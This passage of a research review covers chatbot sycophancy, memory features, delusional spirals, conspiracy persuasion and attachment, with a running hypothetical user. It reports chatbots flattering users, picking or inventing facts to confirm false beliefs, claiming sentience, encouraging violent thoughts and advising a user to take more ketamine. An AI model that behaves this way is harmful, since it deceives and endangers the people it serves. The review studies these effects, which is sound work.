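Raters often favoured agreement when the user was right, which is reasonable. There were exceptions, such as invalid moral claims, where the gap was 23.4 points in Chatbot Arena but −2.3 in Community Alignment. These results make it less likely that sycophancy comes simply from a general human taste for flattery. Training on such ratings could still cause sycophancy, because a reward model could learn from cases where agreement was deserved to reward agreement in general. The researchers did not test this by training models on the ratings.

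Developers also train models using AI graders, which score replies against written criteria. The team had Claude Opus write criteria for 20 values, such as supportiveness and empathy. The criteria for "social harmony" rewarded replies that "avoid contentious corrections even when the user is factually wrong". A small Llama model trained on such criteria agreed inappropriately in 39.9% of cases, compared with 36.9% after training on the opposite criteria. The team had chosen the 20 values because they seemed likely to encourage sycophancy. Among 20 values picked at random, some encouraged it and others discouraged it. The experiment therefore identifies a possible cause of sycophancy but does not measure how much it contributes to sycophancy in commercial chatbots.

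### Evidence that models hold their ground

Personal context did not make GPT-5.1 or Claude Opus 4.6 much more agreeable. In mathematics, GPT-5.2 adopted the user's error in at most 0.5% of cases with any of the three commercial memory systems.

Plain repetition also has little effect on most models. Hedrih (2026), in *AI chatbots can flip-flop on false claims when users keep repeating them*, describes a study by Jordan Rodriguez and colleagues in *Scientific Reports*. The researchers repeated each of 100 false statements 50 times in a single conversation with each of seven models. ChatGPT 3.5 affirmed the falsehood in 12.3% of its replies, Gemini 1.5 Pro in 3.1%, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet in 0.08%, or four replies out of 5,000. The other four models stayed below 1.5%. ChatGPT 3.5 agreed more often as the repetition continued, affirming 3 of the statements at the first prompt and 18 at the fiftieth.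 According to the University of Arizona's *Study*, four models corrected all their errors when given a second chance.

The study is good evidence that insistence alone rarely overturns a well-known fact. It tested older models without stored memory, using obviously false claims such as "Cheese is green", so it does not contradict the findings about moral dilemmas and personal advice. Other kinds of pressure work better than repetition. Illingworth's *I Told ChatGPT I Was a Scientist* (2026) describes a test by UNESCO and University College London in which all 15 models gave up a significant share of their correct answers about climate when researchers objected, mostly at the first objection. RIT's *Research reveals which popular generative AI chatbots lie* reports that Gemini and DeepSeek accepted falsehoods nearly half the time after subtle prompts, such as a question about a film scene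 that did not exist.

### Remedies and what they cost

Bensal and colleagues tried several changes to Mem0, the system with the highest sycophancy rates on the dilemmas. They also tested whether each version still recalled useful facts, using 1,986 questions about long dialogues. Unmodified, Mem0 had a sycophancy rate of 41.0% on the dilemmas and answered 73.6% of the recall questions correctly.

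- **Warning the model that notes may contain opinions or mistakes** cut sycophancy to 26.5% and recall to 72.6%.
- **Extracting notes from the assistant's replies as well as the user's** cut sycophancy to 20.3% and raised recall to 75.2%. However, the software often recorded the assistant's correction as part of the user's own view.
- **Replacing the notes with a prose summary of both sides** cut sycophancy to 12.8% and raised recall to 75.7%. The summaries had no way of updating, so they would probably get worse as contradictions piled up over months.

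Better record-keeping can reduce sycophancy without making the memory less useful, although even with the summaries, sycophancy was about twice as common as with the full transcript.

Warnings had larger drawbacks in the tests by Xiang and colleagues. Telling a model to use memory cautiously improved accuracy by 31.6 points when the model had the full dialogue and had to weigh a memory against evidence. But it lowered accuracy by 13 to 21 points on tasks where the model should have used the user's preferences. Asking "Are you sure?" was worse, reducing average accuracy by 10 to 28 points, so a user who checks advice this way may get a less reliable answer.

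Bhattacharjee and colleagues suggest leaving out the user's profile when a question calls for correction. That is easier for a question about DNA than for Ana's, which mixes facts, values and family loyalty. Jain and colleagues propose comparing a personalised reply with one written without the user's history, and showing users which memories influenced an answer. Such a comparison could have shown that Ana's donation advice left out the hardship fund, but they have not tested whether it would work in practice.

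### The memory features people actually use

None of these memory studies tested the built-in memory of ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini. Jain and colleagues say that companies do not offer built-in memory through the interface researchers use to run models in bulk, so the team built a simple substitute. Mem0, MemOS and Zep are commercial products, but developers use them to build other applications. Consumer chatbots may select and present memories differently. For instance, Claude's default settings save no notes on religious belief, so an experiment that inserted a note about Ana's doubts would overstate the effect of saved memory under those settings.

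The histories are also short. The longest real ones cover two weeks, and the benchmarks use invented users. Jain and colleagues expect stronger mirroring over longer periods but have not measured it. Each memory test also scored single replies to prepared questions, whereas Ana responds to each answer and her response shapes the next one. Jain and colleagues recommend field studies in which people ask a chatbot test questions in their own chat windows and assess the replies. Such studies could test the real memory features after months of real conversation, even if the companies never reveal how the software works.

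## How can repeated conversation entrench a false belief, and can it correct one?

An agreeable chatbot could strengthen a false belief by supporting a suspicion when a person voices it. The person then becomes surer and voices it more often, which brings more support. The result is called a delusional spiral. *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians* (Chandra, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues, 2026) models this loop mathematically. The user in the model reasons by Bayes' rule, the standard rule for revising a belief from evidence, so any error comes from what she hears and what she assumes about the chatbot.

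### One round of the model

Nobody can check whether Ana is right about her church's teaching, so take a simpler belief. In the sixth week she begins to suspect that the choir has turned against her, and suppose that it has not. The choir's messages arrive in her email, which she has connected to the chatbot. With the paper's settings, two in five messages sound cold if the choir still likes her, and three in five if it has turned against her. Ana knows these rates and starts out undecided, at 50%. Each round has four steps:

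1. Ana states a view. The surer she is of her suspicion, the more likely she is to voice it: at 70% belief, she voices it 70% of the time.
2. The chatbot reads two messages from the choir.
3. It mentions one of them. An impartial chatbot picks at random and reports truthfully. A sycophantic one makes whichever claim best supports what Ana has just said.
4. Ana updates her belief, assuming that the chatbot picked at random.

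Her update multiplies the odds on her suspicion by the strength of the evidence:

new odds = old odds × (chance of the claim if the suspicion is true ÷ chance of the claim if it is false)

Each report of a cold message multiplies the odds by (3/5) ÷ (2/5) = 1.5, and each report of a warm one divides them by 1.5, so only the difference between the two counts matters. Once Ana has received twelve more cold reports than warm ones, the odds are 1.5¹², or about 130 to 1, and she is over 99% sure of something false. Chandra and colleagues call it a catastrophic spiral if a user reaches 99% confidence in a false belief within 100 rounds.

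### Selecting facts and inventing them

The choir sends a cold message in 40% of rounds. An impartial chatbot reports cold messages at that rate, so Ana's belief tends to move towards the truth. A sycophantic chatbot that can invent messages will report a cold one every time she voices her suspicion.

A truthful sycophant can do so only if at least one of the two messages is cold, which happens in 1 − (3/5)² = 64% of rounds. When Ana says that the choir still likes her, it reports a cold message only if both are cold, or (2/5)² = 16% of the time. If q is her current belief in the suspicion, the chance that the next report is cold is

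0.64q + 0.16(1 − q) = 0.16 + 0.48q.

| Ana's belief in the suspicion | Impartial | Truthful but selective | Inventing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 40% | 40% | 50% |
| 71% | 40% | 50% | 71% |
| 90% | 40% | 59% | 90% |

While Ana is undecided, the selective chatbot reports cold messages as often as the impartial one, but their rates differ once she leans one way. When her belief in the falsehood is above about 71%, more than half of the selective chatbot's reports support it, so on average they move her further towards it. Three more cold reports than warm ones would take her from 50% to 77%, past that tipping point. If the conversation could go on for ever, the selective chatbot would, with these settings, give her about a 15% chance of reaching 99% confidence in the falsehood, compared with 0.8% for the impartial chatbot and 50% for the inventing one.

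Chandra and colleagues also simulated chatbots that were sycophantic in only some replies, with 10,000 conversations at each level. The rate of catastrophic spirals rose with the share of sycophantic replies. Even when only one reply in ten was sycophantic, the rate was significantly higher than with an impartial chatbot, whether the chatbot was truthful or invented claims. A chatbot that invented claims at random, whatever the user said, also caused spirals, but fewer than a sycophantic one that invented claims. In the model, therefore, false information is harmful by itself and more harmful when tailored to the user.

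The tipping point is 71% only if the chatbot selects in every reply. It rises to about 92% if the chatbot selects in half of its replies, and there is no tipping point if it selects in fewer than roughly 42% of them. Occasional selection still raises the risk, because it weakens the tendency to return to the truth after an unlucky run of cold messages.

### A user who expects flattery

The researchers then considered a better-informed user, who knows how a sycophantic chatbot chooses its replies but not how often the chatbot is sycophantic. She estimates that frequency during the conversation, and if the chatbot's reports keep matching what she has just said, she trusts them less.

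Spirals became much rarer. When the chatbot invented facts, the rate of spirals stayed significantly above the impartial baseline if between 10% and 50% of replies were sycophantic. It fell at higher levels of sycophancy because the flattery was easy to detect. A chatbot that selected which true facts to share was harder to detect. It caused more spirals in informed users than the inventing chatbot did, and the rate kept rising as sycophancy increased.

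These remaining effects are small because probability theory limits how often a reasoner with correct assumptions can be badly wrong. Starting from 50%, an informed user reaches 99% confidence in a falsehood at most about 1% of the time, averaged over the levels of sycophancy she considered possible. Chandra and colleagues reply that even a small increase matters when a product has a billion users. The large effects in the paper come from the uninformed user, who updates perfectly but never questions her assumption that the chatbot is impartial. The term "ideal Bayesian" is too generous for this user, since she can hear her own opinion confirmed a hundred times without becoming suspicious.

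### What the model leaves out

The tipping point depends heavily on the assumption that the user has no other source of information. Suppose a friend in the choir also tells Ana about one message per round, picked at random. The tipping point for the truthful, selective chatbot then rises from 71% to about 92%. With two such reports per round there is no tipping point, because the outside evidence outweighs the chatbot's selection even when Ana is almost certain. Chandra and colleagues did not simulate outside reports, but these results follow from their settings. They also suggest why withdrawing from other people could be dangerous.

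The model also assumes that the user never leaves the conversation. A real person might get bored, go to choir practice or ask a friend directly, and any of these could end the spiral. The model leaves out beliefs between the two extremes, such as that one singer is annoyed and the rest have hardly noticed.

The model also counts every claim as new evidence. In a real conversation, the chatbot may bring up the same cold message ten times. A careful person would count it once, while a less careful one might become more certain with each mention, so this assumption could make the danger look larger or smaller than it is.

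Finally, it is unclear how sycophantic real chatbots are in the Bayesian model's sense. Chandra and colleagues cite a range of 50% to 70% from an evaluation of several leading chatbots on medical and mathematical questions. But in that evaluation the chatbots switched from a correct answer to an incorrect one in only 14.7% of cases. The repetition study in *Scientific Reports*, in which most chatbots rarely affirmed obvious falsehoods, also suggests a lower figure. Hedrih adds that some chatbots in that study swung between accepting and rejecting the same statement, which in the Bayesian model would push a user's belief back and forth. Both studies measured agreement with false answers, but not how often a chatbot selects true statements that support what the user already believes.

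### A rule-discovery experiment

Batista and Griffiths (2026), in *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI*, tested a similar idea on people. They began with a chatbot that draws its examples from the user's own hypothesis instead of from the world. Such examples contain no news about whether the hypothesis is true. If h is a hypothesis, d₀ what the user knew at the start and d₁ the chatbot's example, then on average across users

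E[p(h | d₀, d₁)] = p(h | d₀).

If 30% of users start with the same false belief, about 30% will still hold it after the conversation. But each of them will have seen a series of examples that fit the belief and become more confident in it.

In the experiment, 557 participants did a version of a puzzle that the psychologist Peter Wason introduced in 1960. They saw the numbers 2-4-6, guessed the rule behind them and rated from 0 to 100 how likely their guess was to be right. A chatbot running on GPT-5.1 then showed them another sequence, and they guessed again, for three rounds in all. The rule was that all three numbers are even, but many people guess something narrower, such as "even numbers that go up by two". They can't discover that this guess is wrong from 8-10-12, which fits it, but they can from 2-8-14, which follows the rule and goes up by six.

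| Sequences from the chatbot | Found the rule | Average change in confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Random even numbers | 29.5% | −56.8 |
| Chosen to contradict the guess | 14.1% | −20.6 |
| Chosen to fit the guess | 8.4% | +9.5 |
| No instruction on choosing sequences | 5.9% | +5.4 |

The ordinary chatbot did about as badly as one told to confirm every guess. The effect on confidence is the firmest result. Among people who never found the rule, confidence rose by 10.5 points with confirming sequences and fell by 15.8 with contradicting ones. In the random condition, 16.1% of participants gave no final confidence rating, but that is too few to explain so large a drop.

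The evidence on discovery is weaker. The difference in discovery rates between confirming and contradicting sequences could be due to chance, and the clear difference is between random sequences and the ordinary chatbot. Whether the ordinary chatbot was sycophantic is also debatable. Batista and Griffiths acknowledge that it may have interpreted a stated guess as a request for examples that fit. In a fifth condition, the chatbot had instructions to praise participants and make them feel intelligent, and 11.8% found the rule, twice the share with the ordinary chatbot. In this task, the choice of examples seems to have mattered more than flattery.

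### One conversation with an agreeable chatbot

*Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence* (Rathje, Ye and colleagues, 2025) reports three experiments with 3,285 participants on political attitudes, which people tend to have more invested in than a rule about numbers. Hedrih (2026) describes the design in *Sycophantic chatbots inflate people's perceptions that they are "better than average"*. In the first experiment, 1,083 Americans talked briefly about gun control with a chatbot that validated their view, one that questioned it, or one with no special instructions. A control group talked about cats and dogs. The second experiment covered abortion, immigration and universal healthcare.

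Chatbots that validated people made their attitudes more extreme and more certain, and chatbots that questioned them had the opposite effect. The third experiment, which tested facts and praise separately, found that one-sided facts accounted for most of the change in attitudes, while validation accounted for people's enjoyment of the conversation. This fits the mathematical model, in which a chatbot misleads by selecting evidence and its tone has no effect.

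*Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) found a comparable effect in personal quarrels. In three preregistered experiments with 2,405 participants, a single interaction with a sycophantic chatbot made people more convinced that they were right and less willing to take responsibility and repair the relationship. In some of the experiments, participants discussed their own real conflicts, much as Ana did after arguing with the pastor.

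Neither set of trials establishes that an ordinary chatbot does this. *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (Conlon and Schwardmann, 2026) points out that Rathje and colleagues found no effect on political attitudes from standard models without special instructions. It also notes that Cheng and colleagues compared a sycophantic chatbot with a deliberately unsycophantic one, so the difference between the two does not show what would have happened without AI.

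Their own experiment included that comparison. Each of 1,500 participants made ten decisions from a set of 30, such as how to invest money, how much to give to a stranger and whether to support a public policy. Participants first said which way they were leaning, then decided either without a chat, after talking to an ordinary chatbot, or after talking to one instructed to be more sycophantic.

The ordinary chatbot gave 63% more arguments for a participant's leaning than against it, which made it sycophantic by the study's measure. Yet compared with no chat, it brought people with opposite leanings closer together by 0.22 standard deviations. On questions with a correct answer, it improved accuracy by 0.12 standard deviations. Of 249 researchers surveyed, 82.3% had predicted that AI advice would push people further apart. The more sycophantic version weakened the convergence but did not leave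 people further apart than no chat did.

The most likely explanation is that the chatbot also mentioned things people had not considered, and that users partly allowed for its tendency to agree with them. Convergence was greater when the chatbot gave a larger share of opposing arguments. The Bayesian model does not capture this because its chatbot makes only one claim per reply, so it can leave out the other side completely. A real reply often contains several arguments, including some the user would rather not hear.

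The experiment is the best evidence that a sycophantic tone need not distort decisions. But each decision followed one short chat about an unfamiliar problem, with no stored memory of the participant. Ana's chatbot has a record of what she has said, and she returns to the same question for weeks. The trials don't show whether people keep allowing for a chatbot's agreeableness over weeks or stop noticing it.

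### Documented cases of delusion

Some people have developed extreme false beliefs during long chatbot conversations. Chandra and colleagues describe Eugene Torres, an accountant with no history of mental illness who began using a chatbot for office tasks in early 2025. Within weeks he believed that he was trapped in a false universe. On the chatbot's advice, he took more ketamine and cut ties with his family, but he survived. Allan Brooks became convinced that he had made a fundamental mathematical discovery. Both men eventually suspected that the chatbot was flattering them, but their false beliefs continued to deepen.

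By late 2025, the Human Line Project, a support organisation, had documented almost 300 cases. Press reports had linked serious cases to at least 14 deaths, and families had filed five wrongful-death lawsuits against AI companies.

*Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (Moore, Anthis and colleagues, 2026) examined 391,562 messages in the chat logs of 19 people who reported psychological harm. A language model labelled the messages, and its labels agreed with the researchers' own about as well as the researchers agreed with one another. More than 80% of the chatbots' messages showed signs of sycophancy, and 21.2% misrepresented the chatbot as sentient. Users showed delusional thinking in 15.5% of their messages. When users disclosed violent thoughts, the chatbot encouraged them in a third of cases.

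These cases don't show how common such delusions are. Participants came forward through a support group, a public appeal or journalists, and the researchers excluded logs that showed no sign of delusion. Nobody knows how many people had similar conversations and came to no harm. The 80% figure for sycophancy also means little without logs from people who did not become deluded. Moore and colleagues also cite a review of psychiatrists' case notes that found 38 patients whose notes suggested that a chatbot may have harmed their mental health. That review did not depend on volunteers, but it could include only people already in psychiatric care who had mentioned a chatbot.

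The cases also can't prove what caused the delusions. People have had delusions about new technology for over a century, including one about an "influencing machine" described in 1919, and a person who is becoming ill may simply talk to whatever is available.

In *The Dynamics of Delusion*, Mehta, Moore and colleagues (2026) tried to separate the two explanations using the order of messages in 19 people's chat logs. They tested whether a delusional message from either the user or the chatbot made later delusional messages from each of them more likely. A statistical model in which chatbots influenced users fitted the logs far better than one in which users influenced chatbots but not the reverse.

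Users influenced chatbots strongly but briefly. Chatbots influenced users less at first, but their influence lasted longer and was the stronger of the two after about two turns. Averaged over whole conversations, the strongest influence was that of a chatbot's earlier messages on its own later ones. This is plausible because the earlier messages remain in its context. Starting a new chat might end that influence, unless a stored note carries the belief into the new chat.

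Timing still does not prove causation. A worsening illness, or a topic both sides keep returning to, could produce the same pattern, and Mehta and colleagues accept that unmeasured factors might explain some of it. An experiment that deliberately encouraged delusions would settle the question but would be unethical.

The Bayesian model omits the effect of feeling understood and validated, which may also play a part in these cases. *Characterizing the spiral*, a review of possible mechanisms, suggests that this feeling can itself make people defer to a chatbot, whatever the chatbot is validating. In the political experiments, facts changed attitudes, while validation only made the chat more enjoyable. But enjoyment could matter more over months than in a single session, because it affects whether a person comes back.

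### Dialogues that raise or lower belief in conspiracies

A chatbot can supply evidence against a belief as readily as for it. Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026), in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, tested both directions in four studies with 3,996 US adults. Each participant named a conspiracy theory they were unsure about, rating it between 25 and 75 on a scale from 0 (definitely false) to 100 (definitely true). They then talked to a chatbot instructed to argue either for or against the theory. The median conversation lasted between five and six minutes in the first three studies and 9.6 minutes in the fourth. The table shows the average change in belief, in points on the same scale.

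| Chatbot | Told to argue for the theory | Told to argue against it |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o with safeguards removed | +13.6 | −12.1 |
| Standard GPT-4o | +11.9 | −12.9 |
| GPT-4o told to use only accurate arguments | +4.6 | −11.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | +23.2 | −17.1 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | +16.1 | −25.3 |
| Grok 4 | +20.9 | −18.5 |

On average, arguments against a theory did not consistently change beliefs more than arguments for it, but they did produce more very large changes. In the first study, 16% of people who heard arguments against a theory moved by at least 40 points, compared with 7% of those who heard arguments in favour. Unlike the other models, GPT-5.2 mostly argued against a theory when instructed to promote it, which lowered belief by 14.0 points.

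Telling GPT-4o to use only accurate arguments cut the harmful effect by about two-thirds and left the beneficial one almost unchanged. Part of the reduction came from conversations in which the chatbot did not argue for the theory. When it did argue for the theory, it still achieved 64% of the standard model's effect by choosing suggestive facts and leaving out their context. Checking each statement for accuracy would not catch this selective use of facts. The truthful sycophant in the Bayesian model works the same way, and here the effect appeared in real people.

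Corrections worked well in the first study. After people had heard a chatbot's case for a theory, they learned that it had misled them, and a second chatbot rebutted its false claims one by one. Their belief fell by 19.2 points, to 5.8 points below where it had started. The test was favourable because the correction came within minutes and addressed exactly what they had heard, whereas Ana's chatbot would have no list of its own omissions to correct.

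Such dialogues probably work mainly through their arguments, rather than because people regard a machine as neutral. PsyPost's *AI conversations can reduce belief in conspiracies* reports that they lower belief whether or not people recognise the AI as AI. *Chatbots reduce health-related conspiracy beliefs*, a trial, concluded that they work despite people perceiving the chatbot as AI, not because of it.

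People may still be reluctant to seek those arguments out. In the experiments by Rathje and colleagues, participants preferred talking to sycophantic chatbots, which they saw as unbiased, over disagreeable ones, which they saw as highly biased. Yet the disagreeable chatbots made their attitudes less extreme, so people can learn from a chatbot they consider biased if they keep talking to it. Participants in a trial have agreed to do that, but people at home can close the window or ask for a more sympathetic answer.

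The results also may not extend to people in a delusional spiral. Costello and colleagues chose participants who were undecided, while psychiatrists define a delusion as a fixed belief that does not change despite conflicting evidence. Mehta and colleagues note that contradicting a delusion is often ineffective. A chatbot that presents the other side is therefore more likely to persuade Ana in the sixth week, when she is unsure about the choir, than it would be once she was certain.

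## What do weeks of conversation change in attachment, reliance and ties to other people?

Friends and relatives can disagree with Ana and tell her things the chatbot does not know, and in the Bayesian model such outside reports made her much harder to mislead. She could lose this protection by seeing people less, or by seeing them as often as before but no longer telling them her doubts. Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026) argue in *Sycophantic AI Makes Human Interaction Feel More Effortful and Less Satisfying* that the main long-term risk of sycophantic AI is that it may gradually change the relationships that would otherwise keep its influence in check.

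### Turning a chatbot's warmth up and down

In the largest trial of repeated conversation, Kirk and colleagues compared relationship-avoiding and relationship-seeking versions of one model with 3,534 UK adults. The relationship-seeking versions' replies included jokes, simulated emotion, claims of personal experience and expressions of interest in the user's life. The researchers used Llama-3.1-70B, whose parameters are public, so they could alter its internal workings instead of only giving it instructions.

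As the model processes text, each of its layers represents every token as a long list of numbers. The team trained a further list, called a steering vector, on about 16,000 pairs of replies, one warm and one distant. Adding the vector at one layer makes warm replies more likely, and subtracting it makes distant ones more likely. If h is the model's own list and v is the steering vector, the altered list is

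h + λv,

where λ works like the setting of a dial. Each participant talked to a version with one of five settings, from −1 (the coldest) to +1 (the warmest). A setting of 0 left the model as it was.

This dial is harder for users to override than an instruction. When simulated users asked the chatbot to change its manner midway, strongly steered versions moved by less than 0.25 points on a ten-point scale, while models given only instructions moved by about four. The dial also changed sycophancy, which rose in a separate test from 36.9% at a setting of −1.5 to 88.6% at +1.5, so some of the effects attributed to warmth in the trial may be effects of agreement.

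Of the participants, 2,028 signed up to talk to the chatbot for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. The other 1,506 had a single session and answered more questions about a month later. The researchers also randomised whether people discussed UK policy or their own wellbeing.

### Liking falls while attachment grows

In the first session, people rated the relationship-seeking versions 11 points more engaging than the relationship-avoiding ones on a 0–100 scale. By the twentieth session, the gap had shrunk to 4 points because people found the relationship-seeking versions less engaging over time and the relationship-avoiding ones more engaging. At that rate, the gap would have closed in a little over two more weeks, but the trial ended before then.

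Attachment, by contrast, grew over the month. Each week, participants rated how sad they were that the week's conversations had finished, which the researchers call separation distress. These ratings were 6.0 points higher with relationship-seeking versions of the chatbot. They rose by 1.9 points a week across all versions, and slightly faster with the relationship-seeking ones. Meanwhile, participants' sense that the chatbot understood them fell by 1.7 points a week. Excitement also fades in human friendships, but people usually come to feel better understood.

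Much of the rise in sadness came in the last week, when participants were about to lose the chatbot for good. People who had not become more attached would probably have felt sadder then too, so other measures of attachment are needed. At the end of the trial, 44% of participants chose to spend extra, unpaid time saying goodbye to the chatbot. The odds of doing so were twice as high after a month as after a single session, although the researchers did not randomly assign people to the two groups. A month with a relationship-seeking version also raised people's stated likelihood of seeking AI companionship in future by 5.8 points, while a single session had no detectable effect a month later.

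Engagement, attachment and the wish for future companionship all peaked at a moderate warmth setting of about +0.5, and the warmest version put some people off. The team also scored the warmth of 100 AI models released between 2023 and 2025. The median for 2025 models was +0.28, closer to +0.5 than to any other setting in the trial.

The topic of conversation affected people's reliance on the chatbot more than its warmth did. The researchers measured reliance by asking people whether they wished they could take problems to the chatbot between sessions and whether they had used its information or advice. Warmer, relationship-seeking versions raised reliance by 2.7 points. Talking about personal matters instead of policy raised it by 8.6 points, and this gap widened from 7.2 points in the first week to 10.1 in the fourth. Some gap is unsurprising, since a chat about government policy rarely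 yields advice people can act on, but that does not explain why the gap kept growing.

In 23% of participants, separation distress rose while liking fell. The researchers treat this combination as a possible sign of dependence. A relationship-seeking chatbot and personal topics together produced one extra case of this pattern for every 11 people, compared with a relationship-avoiding chatbot and policy topics. The classification used only the direction of each person's trend, so it could include someone who became slightly sadder in the final week.

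People gained no measurable long-term benefit from the warmth. The difference in emotional health between relationship-seeking and relationship-avoiding versions was 0.00 standard deviations, with a confidence interval from −0.05 to 0.05, so any effect was probably very small. Social health did not differ detectably either. At the end of the month, people who had discussed personal matters had slightly worse emotional health (by 0.06 standard deviations) than those who had discussed policy. Compared with the single-session group, the policy conversations seemed to help and the personal ones seemed to make no difference, though this comparison was not randomised. People who discussed personal matters may therefore have missed a benefit rather than been harmed.

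### Sycophancy and the people one would normally ask

The trial by Kirk and colleagues changed warmth and agreement together, so it cannot separate their effects. Ibrahim and colleagues varied agreement on its own. They gave three versions of GPT-4o the same instructions about tone and style, but one affirmed the user's views, one stayed neutral and one challenged them. For three weeks, 1,364 US adults either had 12 conversations with one of these versions or used no chatbot for the study. Those assigned a chatbot chose from 16 personal topics, such as ending a friendship or neglecting sleep, in which uncritical support could do harm. The researchers reset the chat history after every conversation, so the chatbot's effects cannot be due to memory of earlier conversations.

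Participants rated, on a seven-point scale, how inclined they were to seek personal advice from the chatbot and from close friends and family. The gap between the two ratings was 0.37 points (0.19 standard deviations) smaller for users of the sycophantic chatbot than for users of the neutral one. By the end, users of the sycophantic chatbot were nearly as inclined to seek advice from it as from close friends and family.

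They were also less satisfied with their real-world social contact, scoring 5.51 out of 7 compared with 5.70 in the neutral group, a difference of 0.20 standard deviations. The team had listed this measure in advance as exploratory, so the result needs replication more than the one about advice. The two groups did not differ detectably in how much time they spent with other people.

The researchers attribute the effect on satisfaction to people comparing their friends with the chatbot. Participants in the neutral group felt better understood by other people than by the chatbot, by 0.56 points. In the sycophantic group the gap was only 0.13 points. This smaller gap statistically accounted for 41% of the effect. But the study did not randomise how well understood people felt, and someone already disappointed in their friends might also find a chatbot more understanding.

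The team used a further 1,099 people to test another possibility, that the sycophantic chatbot had turned people against those they had quarrelled with. People who had one sycophantic conversation did not blame the other person more than people who had a neutral conversation. Cheng and colleagues, by contrast, found that people were less willing to repair the relationship. Both results could hold, since a person can lose interest in making up without blaming the other person more.

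An experiment with 592 people suggests how the change in relationships might begin. After one conversation about a personal problem, users of the sycophantic chatbot expected to need more effort to make a friend, partner or relative understand it, by 0.18 standard deviations. They also felt more strongly, by 0.26 standard deviations, that they had already talked about the problem enough. The researchers did not check whether people went on to discuss it with someone close to them. But if Ana comes away feeling that she has talked the quarrel through, she has less reason to raise it with the friend who saw it and thinks she was unfair.

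All these effects are small, and parts of the design made them easier to detect. The conversations covered topics where flattery is harmful, and the neutral chatbot was unusually impartial because a second step removed any remaining validation from its replies. An ordinary chatbot probably falls between the sycophantic and neutral versions. However, the main effects were not concentrated among people with weak social ties or high prior trust in AI. When 500 participants tried all three styles without labels, 54.6% wanted to continue with the sycophantic one. They were more likely than others to say that it understood them best, but no more likely to say that it gave the most useful advice.

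### Life with and without a chatbot

The finding that time with others did not fall comes from comparing one chatbot with another, which would not detect a drop that both caused equally. In *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) compared use with abstinence. They asked 625 regular ChatGPT users in the US to give up AI assistants for either two weeks or one day, while a browser extension blocked 36 AI services.

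Loneliness fell by 0.10 standard deviations more in the two-week group. This group also had more in-person contact and felt more socially supported. Two weeks after the break ended, the difference in loneliness was 0.16 standard deviations. The benefit was larger for people who had held a ChatGPT account longer, but it did not depend on their daily time on AI.

Only 3.2% of these users' conversations were about relationships or personal reflection, so few of the users had been treating the chatbot as a friend. Some said that during the break they had asked relatives for recipes or colleagues for ideas. Small requests like these also expose people to other views. If Ana had asked another singer how to word her apology to the choir, the singer would probably have had an opinion about the quarrel.

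There are reasons for caution. Participants knew which group they were in, earned money for abstaining and rated their own loneliness. About 26% of the one-day group dropped out before the final survey, compared with 14% of the two-week group. Everyone had agreed beforehand to give up AI for $40 a week, which probably excluded the people most dependent on it. The two-week group also reported feeling more autonomous at the follow-up, by 0.18 standard deviations, but this result is borderline and had not appeared when the break ended. It also measures only how free people felt to choose, and Ana could feel free while hearing only one side of the case.

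Giving people a chatbot has not produced the opposite effect as clearly. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026) describes a 21-day trial in which 183 people either chatted daily with an AI companion or played word games. The trial found no overall effect on loneliness, social health or relationships. But with about 90 people in each group, a trial can reliably detect only differences of about 0.4 standard deviations or more, and the effects Zhao and colleagues found were well below that.

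*How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes a four-week trial with 981 people. Researchers at MIT and OpenAI assigned them to use ChatGPT by text or voice for at least five minutes a day, on personal topics, impersonal topics or anything they liked. On average, loneliness and socialising both fell slightly, but the trial had no group without the chatbot, so the time of year could explain both changes. People who spent longer on it each day were lonelier, more emotionally dependent on it and less sociable at the end, even after adjustment for their starting levels. Participants chose how long to continue beyond the minimum, so this correlation does not show that longer use caused the differences.

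Personal topics slightly lowered emotional dependence in the study by Fang and colleagues but raised reliance in the larger trial by Kirk and colleagues. Fang and colleagues compared personal topics with a free choice of topic and measured distress at being without the chatbot. Kirk and colleagues compared them with policy debates and measured how much people wanted and used the chatbot's advice. The results seem to conflict, but a person may well act on a chatbot's advice without missing the chatbot when it is gone.

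Only one of these studies covers a longer period than Ana's three months. In *Living with AI Companions*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) surveyed 1,182 users of Character.AI, where people talk to invented characters, and surveyed 439 of them again about a year later. Those who used the chatbots intensively at the start were more likely to use them for companionship and confide in them a year later. People who were more engaged at the second survey spent less time with others in person, and those who spent less time with others had lower wellbeing, even after accounting for their wellbeing at the start.

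Zhang and colleagues interpret this as chatbots displacing human contact. But they measured in-person contact only in the second survey, so they cannot show that it fell, or that heavy chatbot use came first. People who lack company may instead turn to chatbots. The abstinence experiment is better evidence that AI use can reduce contact with others, though it lasted only two weeks and participants used AI mostly for practical purposes.

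### What memory adds

Kirk and colleagues gave half their participants a chatbot with memory. After each session, GPT-4o summarised the person's facts, preferences and emotions, along with the advice the chatbot had given, and the software added these summaries to the chatbot's instructions. When asked whether the chatbot seemed to remember their earlier conversations, participants whose chatbot had memory gave an average rating of 83.6 out of 100, compared with 33.0 among those whose chatbot had none.

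Yet memory did not make the chatbot detectably more likeable, engaging or helpful, and it did not affect emotional or social health. Its clearest effects were on how people thought about AI. Memory moved their view of the chatbot 3.0 points away from "tool" and towards "friend", and made AI seem 4.5 points more conscious. Relationship-seeking shifted the same two ratings much further, by 14.5 and 11.0 points.

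In *Tailored to you*, Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues (2026) at Google DeepMind tested the effects of personalisation. They had 992 people talk to a chatbot about relationships for 15 to 20 minutes on each of five days. One group's chatbot knew nothing about them, another's received summaries of their earlier sessions, and a third's received a profile based on a long questionnaire. In all three groups, people felt closer to the chatbot with each session and found it more competent and useful. Neither form of personalisation made closeness grow detectably faster, so most of the change came from repeated exposure.

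The table gives the main differences between the groups, along with the two null results that help to interpret them. The team corrected for the number of tests on preregistered outcomes but not on exploratory ones, so the exploratory results are weaker evidence.

| Outcome | Compared with no personalisation | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Self-rated depth of disclosure | No detectable difference | Preregistered |
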